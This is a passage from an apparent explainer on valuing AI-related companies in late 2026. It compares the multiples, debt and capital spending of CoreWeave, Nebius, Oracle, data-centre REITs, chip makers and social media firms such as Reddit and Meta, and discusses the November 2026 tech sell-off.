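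Backlog is better evidence of future sales than a forecast, because customers have signed contracts for it. It also helps the company borrow. Its value to shareholders depends on what the capacity costs to build and finance, and those costs can differ greatly between two operators with equal backlogs.

### CoreWeave and Nebius

Nebius, based in Amsterdam, is smaller and growing faster. Its revenue rose 68% from the second quarter to the third, reaching $980.8 million, according to EconoTimes' *Nebius Reports $980.8 Million in Q3 Revenue, Up 68% From Q2* (2026). Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* puts revenue for the first nine months at $1.96 billion, so half of it came in the third quarter.

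| Third quarter of 2026 | CoreWeave | Nebius |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.66bn | $0.98bn |
| Growth from a year earlier | 168% | 571% |
| Adjusted EBITDA margin | 59% (second quarter) | 47% |
| Operating margin | 6% | 5% |
| Interest as a share of revenue | 23% | 11% |
| Net loss | $709m | $37.5m |
| 2026 capital expenditure divided by yearly sales pace | 2.6 | 6.9 |

CoreWeave and Nebius have almost the same operating margin, but CoreWeave's loss is much larger relative to its sales, mainly because of interest. Nebius pays less interest relative to its sales, so a given fall in the value of its business should hurt its shareholders less, but this advantage may not last. *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (第一财经, 2026) reports that Nebius expects capital expenditure of about $27 billion in 2026 and $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027. At the third quarter's pace, its yearly revenue is $3.9 billion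 and its adjusted EBITDA $1.9 billion, so nearly all the money must come from lenders, new shareholders or customers who pay in advance.

If investors valued Nebius at the multiples CoreWeave has at $100 a share, Nebius would have an enterprise value of about $26 billion based on sales, or $21 billion based on EBITDA. Investors have good reason to pay more, because much of the equipment Nebius has bought is probably not yet earning rent, so current sales understate what it can produce. If its revenue tripled in a year, an enterprise value of $40 billion would go from 10.2 times sales to 3.4 times. But the lenders or shareholders who finance that growth also get a claim on the business, so an investor who uses next year's sales should also use next year's debt and share count.

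CoreWeave's accounts spread the cost of chips over six years and Nebius's over four. Comparing the two companies on EBITDA removes the effect of that accounting difference, but not the difference in how much each will have to spend on replacements.

### A forward P/E for a loss-making company

Some data services show a forward P/E for companies that lose money under official accounting rules. The services average analysts' forecasts of profit per share, and analysts often forecast adjusted earnings, which can exclude stock pay. Suppose analysts expect an official loss of 50 cents a share, after $1.50 a share of stock pay. Leaving out the stock pay turns that into a profit of $1 a share. At a share price of $60, the service shows a forward P/E of 60, although the same analysts expect an official loss.

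Nebius could produce this result, since it made an adjusted profit of $90.9 million in the third quarter but an official loss of $37.5 million, according to 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026). The official figure included a one-off charge of $49.5 million for converting notes into shares, but adding back only that charge gives a profit of $12 million, so most of the adjusted profit came from other adjustments. Interest of $112.5 million was a real cost on either measure.

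Analysts had, on average, expected an adjusted loss of $271.4 million, so they were off by more than $360 million in a quarter when revenue was less than $1 billion. When errors are that large, analysts' revisions can make a forward P/E appear or disappear within a day.

CoreWeave's results show how easily different definitions of a loss get mixed up. The company lost $1.27 a share under official accounting rules, but Wheatley describes the same $1.27 as a loss before stock pay and compares it with a forecast loss of $1.16. If the forecast did exclude stock pay, the comparison overstates the company's miss.

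### Customers, chips, loans and building sites

CoreWeave gets most of its revenue from a few customers, and Microsoft alone accounted for 67% in 2025. New contracts with Meta, worth up to $14.2 billion, and with OpenAI will reduce its dependence on Microsoft, but OpenAI is a greater credit risk because its costs in 2025 were more than twice its revenue. If losing a customer cut EBITDA by a quarter in the earlier example, and investors still valued the business at 12.5 times EBITDA, its value would fall from 100 to 75. The shareholders' part would fall from 40 to 15, because the debt would still be 60.

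Chips can also lose their value sooner than planned. Take-or-pay contracts protect an operator only until they expire, and newer chips may do the same work more cheaply by then. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, its management software extends the useful life of its equipment. In August 2026, the company's chief executive, Michael Intrator, described near-term capacity as "effectively sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). That is good evidence of demand now, while capacity is scarce, but much weaker evidence of what rents will be in 2030, after several more years of construction.

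Refinancing worried investors most in late 2026. Wheatley reports that yields on some CoreWeave bonds rose above 16%. A bond's yield rises when its market price falls, so CoreWeave does not pay 16% on its existing bonds, but it would have to offer a similar rate to sell new ones. Its net interest in the third quarter was equivalent to an annual rate of about 8% on its average debt. If it had to refinance all $46.9 billion of its debt at 16%, interest would be $7.5 billion a year, about half its annualised third-quarter revenue.

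CoreWeave can avoid most of that cost as long as it can borrow against customer contracts. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, told analysts that at current yields the company would not issue more unsecured debt at the parent level through 2027. It was preparing a loan backed by customer contracts, at a likely yield of 7% to 7.5%, and expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months. It can also sell up to 35 million new shares, which would increase the share count by about 6%. Intrator expects customers and hardware partners such as Nvidia to provide most of the capital for 2027.

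Lenders will finance a contract with a strong customer at 7%, but they want 16% to lend to CoreWeave as a whole, because they are then repaid after the secured lenders and depend on what the chips earn later. Shareholders rank behind even the unsecured bondholders. If they also required 16%, a company whose profit stayed level forever would be worth only about 6 times earnings. The 16% probably overstates the return they expect, because it includes compensation for bonds that may default. Still, it suggests that the 9% or 10% used to value larger companies is too low for a neocloud.

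Separate subsidiaries give the parent company only limited protection. In June, about 90% of CoreWeave's debt was recourse debt, which lenders can also collect from the parent if the pledged chips and contracts don't cover it. CoreWeave had $7.5 billion of debt due within a year and $5.5 billion of available cash. One analyst quoted by Dina called it "a structurally challenged business".

Finally, operators can't earn rent from data centres that aren't ready. CoreWeave had contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts of power at the end of September but was using only about 1.7. Delays at data centres also hit Nebius, according to Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026), and its shares fell after it forecast less revenue for 2026 than analysts expected. If $1 billion of chips, financed at 9%, sits unused for three months, the interest comes to $22.5 million. If the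 chips have a useful life of six years, they also lose about $42 million of their value in that time. CoreWeave's backlog depends on delivery, so a delay can also postpone a customer's obligation to pay.

### Oracle, a mature company with a new debt

Oracle still earns steady profits from the database and business software it has sold for decades. It now also builds data centres for AI customers and finances much of the work with debt. Its capital expenditure rose from $6.9 billion in the fiscal year to May 2024 to $21.2 billion the year after, and has risen further since. Over the same two fiscal years, free cash flow fell from $11.8 billion to about minus $0.4 billion. By late 2025, OpenAI accounted for much of Oracle's contracted future revenue, so Oracle, like the neoclouds, depends on a few customers.

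Unlike CoreWeave, Oracle has a P/E, but that figure covers both its software business and its very different data-centre business. Suppose a software company earns 10 a year and is worth 200, a P/E of 20. It borrows 100 at 7% and builds the data centre from the first example, with rent of 40 and running costs of 12. After ageing charges of 16.7 and interest of 7, the data centre adds 4.3 to yearly profit, ignoring tax. If the share price stays the same, the P/E falls to 14. The shares look cheaper, but they are now riskier. If rent drops by a third, the data centre loses 9 a year, the company earns only 1, and the P/E at the same share price is 200.

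Oracle's software profits make it a safer borrower than a neocloud, because they can cover interest while a data centre stands empty. But this also means that Oracle's shareholders risk losing profits they already have. Investors seem to link Oracle with the neoclouds, since concern about CoreWeave's debt also brought down Oracle's shares in October 2026, according to coverage that Wheatley cites.

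An analyst can value the two parts separately, using a P/E for the software and EV/EBITDA for the data centres, and then subtract the debt. This is more informative than a single P/E, but the analyst has to estimate how to split profit and capital expenditure between the parts.

### Equinix and Digital Realty, the landlords

Tenants of Equinix and Digital Realty usually bring their own computers, so the tenants bear the loss if their chips become obsolete. Both companies are real estate investment trusts, which are largely exempt from US corporate income tax as long as they pay out at least 90% of their taxable income to shareholders.

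Investors value data-centre operators on the cash they could distribute. The usual measure is adjusted funds from operations (AFFO), which is net profit plus property depreciation, minus gains from selling buildings and the regular spending needed to keep the properties in use. Companies also adjust for other non-cash items, and their definitions of AFFO differ.

For example, a landlord collects rent of 100 and pays running costs of 50 and interest of 10. After depreciation of 25, its profit is 15. Adding back the depreciation and subtracting 5 for upkeep gives AFFO of 35. If its shares are worth 700, they trade at 47 times earnings but 20 times AFFO. If the company pays out all of its AFFO, investors receive a cash return of 5% a year.

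The difference is just as large for the real companies. Equinix earned $8.50 a share in 2024 and reported AFFO of about $35. At its year-end price of about $943, it had a P/E of 111 but traded at 27 times AFFO. Digital Realty earned $1.61 a share and traded at about $177, which gave it a P/E of 110 but was 26 times its core funds from operations, a similar measure that does not subtract upkeep. These prices are two years old, so they show how much the choice of measure matters rather than what investors pay in December 2026.

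Adding back ageing charges makes sense for a building that can last for decades with modest upkeep, but much less sense for chips. The indebted operator from the earlier example loses 1 a year after ageing charges of 5. Adding the charges back gives 4, but if it has to spend about 5 a year on replacement chips to keep its customers, subtracting that cost brings the result back to minus 1.

Landlords have steadier cash flow, but it is sensitive to interest rates. They distribute most of their cash, so they have to borrow or sell shares to build anything new, and investors compare their payouts with bond yields. They are also partly exposed to the neoclouds' troubles. CoreWeave's lease liabilities rose from $8.2 billion to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If a neocloud tenant failed, its landlord would keep the building but would have to find another tenant, perhaps while many other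 landlords were doing the same.

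## Why do profitable chip makers and cloud giants trade at ordinary multiples?

Chip makers and cloud giants receive much of the money that AI labs and neoclouds spend, and they make large profits, so the P/E is a meaningful measure for them. Their multiples are surprisingly low. On 5 November 2026 the technology sector of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, closed at 17.1 times the profit analysts forecast for the next twelve months, compared with 17.9 for the whole index. According to Reuters figures in EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Information Technology Sector Trades at Valuation Discount* (2026), the sector had not been cheaper than the index on this measure since 2017.

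The discount is less than 5%, but the sector's multiple fell by much more over the previous year. It was as high as 32 in October 2025, 财联社 reports, citing a note by Keith Lerner, chief investment officer of Truist Wealth.

The sector only partly overlaps with AI companies. It contains Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Micron, Microsoft and Oracle, but also Apple and many software firms. It leaves out Alphabet and Meta, which the index's compilers class as communication services, and Amazon, which they class with retailers. TSMC and the Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix are foreign, so they aren't in the index. The 17.1 therefore covers the big American chip makers but only one of the three cloud giants, Microsoft.

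### How the multiple fell from 32 to 17

A forward P/E falls when the share price drops or when analysts raise their profit forecasts. From the start of 2026 to 21 October, the S&P 500 rose 13.3% and its forecast profit rose 31%, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026). Because forecasts rose faster than prices, the multiple fell 13.5% (1.133 ÷ 1.31 = 0.865).

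The table applies the same arithmetic to the technology sector. The sector's figures are approximate because the price and forecast dates don't match exactly.

| | Share prices | Profit forecasts | Forward P/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, January to 21 October 2026 | +13.3% | +31% | –13.5% |
| Technology sector, October 2025 to November 2026 | roughly unchanged | about +87% | –47% |
| Technology sector, August to November 2026 | –15.2% | +17% | about –28% |

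For the full year, the Nasdaq Composite can stand in for technology share prices. It ended October 2025 at about 23,700 and closed at 24,187 on 4 December 2026, only 2% higher. If the sector's shares were also flat, forecasts must have risen by about 87% for the multiple to fall from 32 to 17.1. Rising forecasts therefore account for almost all of the year's fall in the multiple.

In the autumn, by contrast, falling share prices and rising earnings forecasts each accounted for about half of the fall in the multiple. The sector's shares lost 15.2% between 3 August and 20 November (Yardeni, 2026, *US SECTORS CALL*), and Truist found that analysts had raised technology forecasts by about 17% in the three months to late October. Without that increase, the multiple on 5 November would have been 20, and the sector would not have traded at a discount.

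Forecasts of profit over the next twelve months also rise because time passes. In October 2025 those twelve months ended in October 2026, and a year later they ended in late 2027. If analysts expect a company to earn 100 this year and 130 the next, its forward profit rises 30% over the year without anyone changing their estimate for either year.

Part of the fall in the multiple may therefore have been no surprise to investors. If in October 2025 they had already expected forecasts to rise 87% in a year and wanted a 9% return, the multiple would have dropped from 32 to about 18.7 without any bad news. But analysts were still raising their forecasts in the autumn of 2026, so some of the growth was unexpected good news, which would normally lift share prices but didn't this time.

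### The November sell-off

Chip shares were falling well before the worst day. By 6 November the Philadelphia Semiconductor index had fallen for five straight weeks and lost almost 30%. Investors worried that expensive borrowing would slow data centre construction, and critics said AI shares were in a bubble, according to Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026).

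The midterm elections of 3 November added a political risk. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and some winning candidates wanted to slow data-centre construction, which many voters blame for higher electricity bills. Share prices rose the next day, but on 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq 5.5%, and the chip index was briefly down more than 10%, as Reuters' *Tech-stock rout accelerates retreat from the AI trade* (2026) describes. Most other shares barely moved that week. A version of the S&P 500 that weights every company equally set a record on 4 November and ended the week within about 1% of where it started.

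The second wave of selling was broader. On 20 November the S&P 500 fell another 3.7% and the Nasdaq 5.3%, leaving the S&P 500 more than 10% below its 6 October record (Troise and Veiga, 2026, *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*). All eleven sectors fell that week. The S&P's chip index was down 28.1% for the month, although Yardeni noted that analysts' forecasts were still bullish. *Tech-Crash 2026* (2026), from the German finance site finanzen.net, called the episode the most severe technology sell-off since 2022.

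Prices then recovered quickly, and the following week was Wall Street's best in more than a year (Troise, *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*, 2026). Even so, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were heading for their worst November since 2008 (Reuters, *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week*, 2026).

AI shares fell again on 4 December, and the technology sector lost more than 3.8%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) gives two causes. One was a report that Nvidia would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts, a day after senators questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about suspected diversion of its chips. The other was news that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below the company's target.

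### Where multiples stood in early December

The S&P 500 closed at 7,297 on 4 December, or 19.9 times its companies' 2026 profit and 17.1 times their forecast 2027 profit, based on the FactSet figures in MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026). The technology sector probably still traded at a multiple near 17. Its shares had fallen 2.2% since the start of the month (Yardeni, *US SECTORS CALL*, 2026), and analysts were still raising their forecasts for the whole index.

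A single company's multiple can change so quickly that any one figure is soon out of date. On 4 December, Nvidia fell 7.81%, Broadcom 7.82%, AMD 8.02% and Micron 4.47%, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). Nvidia's fall that day would by itself have cut a forward P/E of 20 to 18.4.

Nvidia's profit is also growing so quickly that its P/E depends more on which year's profit is used than on the day's share price. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, its data-centre revenue alone was $89 billion, up 117% from a year earlier. Four quarters of that revenue, at last fiscal year's profit margin of 56%, would produce about $198 billion of profit, compared with the $120.1 billion Nvidia earned that year. The table shows the P/E for each profit figure at three possible values of the company.

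| Nvidia's market capitalisation | P/E on last fiscal year's profit | P/E at the July quarter's pace |
|---|---|---|
| $3tn | 25 | 15 |
| $4tn | 33 | 20 |
| $5tn | 42 | 25 |

The middle column also shows the multiple of earnings a buyer would have paid if the boom ended and Nvidia's profit fell back to last year's level.

Valuations fell further in Asia. According to 金融界's *科技股估值9年来首次比大盘“便宜”* (2026), Asia-Pacific technology shares had lost an average of 39% that year by early November, and their P/E on forecast 2028 profit had dropped from 23.7 to 14.7. The forward P/E of TSMC, which makes most of Nvidia's chips, had fallen below its long-run average. Samsung traded at 0.79 times forecast 2028 book value and SK Hynix at 0.98 times.

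A price below book value usually means that investors expect a company to earn less on its capital than they require. These ratios compare today's price with a book value two years away, which makes the shares look slightly cheaper than they are. If both share prices rose 10% a year until then, the ratios would be 0.96 and 1.19, still very low for companies whose products AI data centres need. The forecast book values include the profits analysts expect the companies to retain until 2028, so investors either don't expect those profits or expect poor ones afterwards.

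Trailing P/Es are less reliable for the cloud giants than for chip makers, because the reported profits of Amazon and Alphabet include gains on their stakes in AI labs.

### Do investors doubt the forecasts?

The simplest explanation is that investors expect lower profits than analysts do. Lerner and a colleague at Truist, who think the sector is attractive, wrote that "the key risk is earnings estimates", EconoTimes reports.

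Over the past 25 years, analysts have overestimated the S&P 500's profit one year ahead by 5.9% on average, and their forecasts were too high in 16 of those years, according to a FactSet report described by MarketWatch. An error of that size would put the technology sector at 18.1 times next year's profit instead of 17.1. That would remove the sector's discount if the forecasts for other sectors were accurate, but it is far too small to explain the multiple's fall from 32.

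But averages hide the years that matter most. Yardeni (2026) finds in *Are Analysts Irrationally Exuberant About Both Tech and Non-Tech Earnings?* that one-year forecasts are fairly accurate, except that analysts don't anticipate recessions and then have to cut their estimates in a hurry. If investors thought the sector deserved a multiple of 25, a price of 17.1 times forecast profit would imply that they expected profit to be 32% below forecast. An error that large is plausible in a slump but not in an ordinary year.

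Mark (2026), in an investment blog post titled *Forward P/E chart frames tech as cheap by using raised earnings estimates*, objects that forward multiples hide high trailing ones. A company trading at 17 times forecast profit does trade at about 24 times past profit if analysts expect 40% growth. But a high trailing P/E isn't evidence that the growth won't happen, and much of Nvidia's growth has already happened.

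### The peak-profit problem

Investors may accept next year's forecast and still expect profit to fall later. A share that costs 100 and has a forecast profit of 8 looks cheap, with a forward P/E of 12.5. If profit then drops to 3, the same price is about 33 times earnings.

Chip makers are prone to such drops because they sell equipment to customers who are expanding. Suppose those customers own 100 chips, replace a fifth of them each year and also add 40. They buy 60 chips this year. If they stop expanding next year, they need only 28 replacements for their 140 chips, so chip sales fall by more than half even though the customers are using more chips than ever.

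Memory makers' prices also swing while most of their costs stay fixed, so their profits swing even more. A company that makes 100 memory chips for $1 each and sells them for $2 each earns a profit of $100. If the price falls by a quarter, its profit halves. Shares of Micron and SanDisk, another memory maker, both fell more than 20% in the first week of November.

The longer a slump lasts, the more it should lower the share price. The next table assumes that the company pays out all its profit, that profit would grow 1% a year without the slump, and that investors require a 9% annual return.

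| Profit after the first year | Value of the company | P/E on the first year's profit of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 1% a year | 100 | 12.5 |
| Falls to 3 for two years, then recovers fully | 92 | 11.5 |
| Falls to 3 for five years, then recovers fully | 81 | 10.2 |
| Falls to 3 and grows 1% a year from there | 42 | 5.2 |

A two-year slump lowers the company's value by only 8%, because most of that value comes from later years. Its fair P/E is 11.5 just before the slump and about 31 at the bottom. For cyclical companies, a low P/E can therefore be a sign that good times are about to end, and a high one a sign of recovery, the opposite of how most people read the ratio.

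I find this the most convincing explanation for the memory makers, whose prices make sense only if investors think current profits won't last. It fits Nvidia less well. Nvidia's customers have committed to years of building, and a short slump alone would give investors little reason to halve its multiple. They would have to fear a long slump or a permanent loss of sales to rivals.

### A few customers provide the sales

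A small number of companies buy most AI chips. A chip maker with sales of 100, fixed costs of 30 and other costs equal to 30% of sales makes a profit of 40. If a customer that accounts for 40 of those sales halves its orders, sales fall by 20% but profit falls by 35%, to 26. If the share price stayed the same, a P/E of 17 would rise to 26.

Broadcom could lose sales even if demand for AI does not fall. It designs chips with Google, Meta and others, but Google has now hired the Taiwanese company MediaTek as a second design partner for its TPUs. Google could therefore buy more chips than ever while buying fewer from Broadcom. MarketWatch expects investors to look for how much of Google's business Broadcom will keep when it reports its results on 9 December.

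The fall in share prices on 4 December suggests that investors consider not only the direct customers but also the labs behind them. OpenAI's revenue is small compared with the chip makers' combined sales, but news that it had stalled coincided with sharp falls in AMD, Broadcom, CoreWeave and Oracle. We can't tell how much each piece of news contributed, because Nvidia's troubles hit the same shares that day.

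### Cash that goes into buildings

The cloud giants have many customers and large older businesses, so the last two explanations apply less to them. Their problem is that less and less of their profit reaches shareholders as cash.

Suppose a cloud company makes a profit of 100 after deducting 50 for depreciation on its equipment, and spends 140 on new data centres. Its free cash flow is 10. At a market value of 2,000, it trades at 20 times earnings but 200 times free cash flow. If the data centres bring in a lot of extra profit, the spending is worth it and the P/E is the better guide. If they earn little, much of the reported profit was never available to shareholders.

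By the two-phase formula from earlier in this reference, a company that grows 15% a year for five years and 4% after that should trade at a multiple of 23.5 if its new investments earn 30% at first and 20% later. If they earn only 12% throughout, the same growth justifies a multiple of 16. We should therefore expect a fast-growing company to trade at an ordinary multiple if investors think its data centres will earn only slightly more than their cost of capital.

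If this explanation is right, a cut in spending could help the cloud giants. Ohsung Kwon, chief equity strategist at Wells Fargo, argues in 金融界 that Alphabet and Amazon might benefit if investors expect them to reduce capital expenditure. Lerner thinks slower spending would ease the drain on cash and might prolong the boom. But lower spending would also reduce chip makers' sales, so the two groups' shares should diverge when investors expect a slowdown.

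Communication services, the sector that contains Alphabet and Meta, fell 19.7% between 3 August and 20 November, more than the technology sector's 15.2%. Investors seem to have treated the prospect of less building as bad news for everyone, perhaps because they took it as a sign of weak demand for AI.

### Interest rates and politics

The yield on ten-year US government bonds was 5.02% on 4 December, about one percentage point higher than in October 2025. A bond with that yield costs 19.9 times its yearly income, a higher multiple than investors were paying for technology companies' forecast profits. The comparison is rough because a company's profit can grow or vanish while the bond's interest is fixed, but it shows how much competition shares now face from safe investments.

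Higher rates explain at most part of the fall. In the earlier example of a company with ten years of 15% growth ahead, raising the discount rate from 9% to 10% lowers the multiple from 33.2 to 26.4. For the multiple to fall to 17, investors would also have to expect the fast growth to last only between three and four years. Higher rates also affect every company, whereas the technology sector lost its whole premium over the rest of the market.

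Technology shares dropped on 4 December even though yields fell, which doesn't fit this explanation. Yields fell after figures showed that American employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, though investors still put the chance of another rate rise at the Federal Reserve's December meeting at about 95%. Rates also affect demand for chips, because neoclouds and other indebted builders will buy fewer if loans cost more.

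The political risk is real but does not easily explain so large a fall. Morgan Stanley's strategists think Congress is unlikely to restrict data centres severely, according to *芯片股五周跌30%，科技板块估值腰斩，华尔街怎么看？* (樊, 2026). Even in their pessimistic case, companies would postpone some projects to 2028 or 2029 rather than cancel them. If all of a chip maker's future profits arrived a year late, and investors required a 10% annual return, its shares would lose about 9%. Chip shares fell almost 30% in five weeks, and most of those weeks came before the election.

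### Is the sector cheap?

Most of the large brokers were optimistic in November. Lerner argues that investors who paid 32 times earnings had assumed nearly everything would go well, but at about half that multiple they have already allowed for a lot of bad news, so a little good news could raise prices a lot. UBS thought investors were too gloomy about politics, credit and AI spending. HSBC recommended buying American and Asian technology shares and expected Anthropic's flotation to lift the market. The flotation broke records, but the Nasdaq fell 5.3% the next day.

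Mike Wilson of Morgan Stanley called the weeks after the election a good time to buy, and expected the S&P 500 to fall no lower than 7,100. By 20 November it was at about 6,900. To reach Wilson's year-end target of 8,000, the index would have to rise almost 10% from its 4 December close. This doesn't prove Morgan Stanley wrong about the long run, but cheap shares can evidently fall further within days.

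Some optimists relied on past patterns. Jefferies found that after days when the S&P 500 fell more than 4%, it gained 11.9% on average over the next six months. 财联社 reports that the index has had 33 losing streaks of four weeks or more since 1990, and that it was higher three months later in about 80% of cases. The exceptions came during the dot-com crash and the 2008 financial crisis. People who think AI is a bubble predict another case like those, which the averages can't rule out.

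Citi disagreed and cut its rating on American and global technology shares to neutral. Its strategists wanted to see investors become openly pessimistic before recommending the shares. They also argued that technology companies' profit growth is converging with that of other companies, and that when growth slows, investors tend to prefer companies with steady profits and strong balance sheets. Citi still likes the sector in the long term.

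Fourth-quarter forecasts give Citi some support. Analysts expect profit to grow 23.6% at the "Magnificent Seven" (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla) and 30.6% at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500, according to EconoTimes' *FactSet Sees S&P 500’s Other 493 Outpacing Magnificent Seven in Q4 Earnings* (2026). The seven last lagged in late 2022. If the giants no longer grow faster than other companies, investors have little reason to pay a higher multiple for them. But the 493 include Broadcom, Micron and AMD, so part of their growth also comes from AI and would disappear in the same slump.

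Michael Martin, a trader quoted by 财联社, refused to buy because he thought a lower price only meant that a company was worth less, not that it was a better investment. That would be true if the market always priced companies correctly, but then no stock would be cheap or expensive.

Ed Yardeni, who runs a research firm, takes a position in between. Yardeni called the sell-off a correction, not the end of a bubble, but recommended holding technology shares at no more than their index weight. In September, Yardeni (2026) had written in *Tech Is Top Dog Again As Investors Conclude It Is Cheap* that the sector was cheap provided analysts' "exuberant" expectations were rational.

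Morningstar makes the most detailed case that the shares are cheap, because it values each company separately instead of comparing multiples. *2027 Stock Market Outlook* (Sekera, 2026) puts American shares at 11% below fair value at the end of November. Almost all of the gap came from Nvidia, Alphabet, Broadcom, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Tesla. Without them, the market was 1% above fair value. If the seven make up a third of the market's value, they trade about 28% below Morningstar's fair value.

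Sekera thinks share prices already allow for strong growth in 2027 and 2028, but that investors underestimate the three to five years after that. The disagreement is therefore about profits that no forward P/E includes. If profits peak in 2028, the shares could prove expensive even if next year's forecasts are right. Morningstar would normally consider buying more American shares at a discount of over 10%, but it is holding back because companies have yet to show that customers will use and pay for AI on the scale the spending requires.

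## How do social media and software firms compare on the same measures?

Investors valued social media and software firms on ordinary profits for years before the AI boom, so these firms' multiples are useful for comparison with those of AI companies. AI now affects these firms too. Meta spends as much on data centres as some cloud giants do, and shareholders worry that AI will replace older software firms' products.

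### How an advertising platform makes money

When someone opens a social media app, the platform runs an automatic auction for each ad slot. Advertisers have already set how much a click or a sale is worth to them. The platform estimates how likely the user is to respond to each ad and generally shows the one with the highest expected value. Its revenue is the number of users, times the number of ads each one sees, times the average price per ad.

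Suppose a platform has 100 million daily users who each see 20 advertisements a day, and advertisers pay $5 per thousand views. That brings in $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion a year. If serving each user costs $5 a year and engineers, sales staff and everything else cost $1.5 billion, the platform makes $1.65 billion before tax, a margin of 45%. Gaining or losing 10% of its users would change revenue by $365 million but costs by only $50 million, so profit would rise or fall by 19%.

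An AI lab can also have a high margin on serving customers. Tunguz estimates Anthropic's at 85%, close to Meta's 82% in 2025. But Anthropic has to keep paying for new models, because customers soon stop using old ones. People stay on Instagram because their friends and favourite creators are there, so Meta would keep most of its users for a while even if it stopped improving the app. Meta has also made a profit every year since it went public in 2012, which gives analysts a long record to forecast from.

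### Why the platforms' multiples differ

The table compares five platforms at the end of 2025, using each company's profit and sales for that year. Meta's multiples come from Stock Analysis' *Meta Platforms, Inc. (META)* (2026), and the others are approximate. Prices have changed a lot since then, but the reasons the multiples differ still apply.

| End of 2025 | Revenue growth | Net margin | Price-to-sales | Trailing P/E |
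|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 69% | 24% | 20 | 88 |
| Meta | 22% | 30% | 8.3 | 28 |
| Tencent | 14% | 30% | 6.5 | 22 |
| Pinterest | 16% | 10% | 4 | 42 |
| Snap | 11% | loss | 2.3 | none |

Reddit's multiples were the highest because it was growing three times as fast as Meta. Pinterest grew more slowly than Meta but had a higher P/E because it earned only 10 cents of profit per dollar of sales. If it had earned 30 cents, as Meta did, its P/E would have been about 14. Investors were therefore paying a low price for Pinterest's sales and expecting more of those sales to become profit. Snap's price-to-sales ratio was even lower because it has never made a yearly profit.

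Tencent, the Chinese owner of WeChat, earned the same margin as Meta but grew more slowly. It also sells games, payment services and cloud computing. Investors may require a higher return because of the risk of new Chinese regulation or American restrictions.

Investors can quickly lose confidence in a fast-growing platform, as happened with Reddit. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue rose 53% to $895 million (EconoTimes, *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further*, 2026) and it earned $283.3 million, or $1.40 a share (dpa-AFX, *Reddit, Inc. Q3 Income Climbs*, 2026). Its net margin of 32% was higher than Meta's in 2025. But its shares initially fell 12.6% (FinancialContent, *Reddit (NYSE:RDDT) surprises with Q3 2026 sales but stock drops 12.6%*, 2026). Insider Monkey's *Reddit’s Ad Sales Grew 54% as U.S. Daily Users Fell* later reported that they had fallen 29.2% since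 the results, though some of that drop may have come from the wider November sell-off.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* that Reddit's daily audience stalled at 130.3 million. Many people reach Reddit through search engines, and in October the number who did so fell by an average of more than a million a week. Reddit warned that if this continued, its daily audience could shrink by a low double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter. It also forecast revenue of about $1 billion for the quarter. To reach that with 12% fewer users, it would have to raise revenue per user by 27% in one quarter. Christmas advertising would provide some of the increase, but Reddit can't keep raising revenue per user indefinitely to make up for a shrinking audience.

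The fall made Reddit's shares look cheaper on past profit, but they are a bargain only if its audience stops shrinking.

### Meta, an advertising firm that spends like a cloud giant

Meta's advertising business is growing well, with revenue up 26% to $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. But capital expenditure rose from $19.4 billion a year earlier to $34.9 billion, or 54 cents per dollar of revenue, and free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion.

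Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026. Greenfield Growth's *The Weekly Comps* gives forecasts of $200 billion for Amazon and $185 billion for Alphabet, and puts Microsoft's spending in its fiscal year to June at $115.9 billion, excluding finance leases. These three companies rent much of their capacity to other companies, whereas Meta has to earn its return mainly from advertising and its own AI products.

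If Meta's $140 billion of equipment lasts six years and shareholders require a 9% annual return, the equipment has to bring in about $31 billion a year after running costs. Meta's third-quarter revenue was $13.3 billion higher than a year earlier, or $53 billion at an annual rate, so an extra $31 billion is conceivable. But we don't know how much of the increase came from AI, and Meta plans to buy a similar amount or more in later years.

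So far, Meta's costs have risen as much as its revenue. Meta (2026) reported an operating profit of $22.9 billion on revenue of $56.3 billion in the first quarter. In the third quarter, revenue was $8.3 billion higher, but operating profit before a large legal charge was again $22.9 billion, so the margin fell from 41% to 35%. In January, Meta had forecast total expenses of $162 billion to $169 billion for the year and said that infrastructure would account for most of the growth.

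The legal charge also makes Meta's P/E hard to interpret. A settlement with a group of state attorneys general over harm to young users cut third-quarter profit from $7.40 to $3.83 a share. *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ: META) Has Shed 20% From Its Peak* (Prior, 2026) reports that the shares traded at around $650 on 10 November, about 20% below their recent high. At that price, with third-quarter profit multiplied by four, the P/E was 22 excluding the charge and 42 including it. The lower figure is the better guide to a normal year, but a company that regularly faces large penalties can't treat them all as exceptional. On the day of the results, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $25 billion, and Meta plans to appeal.

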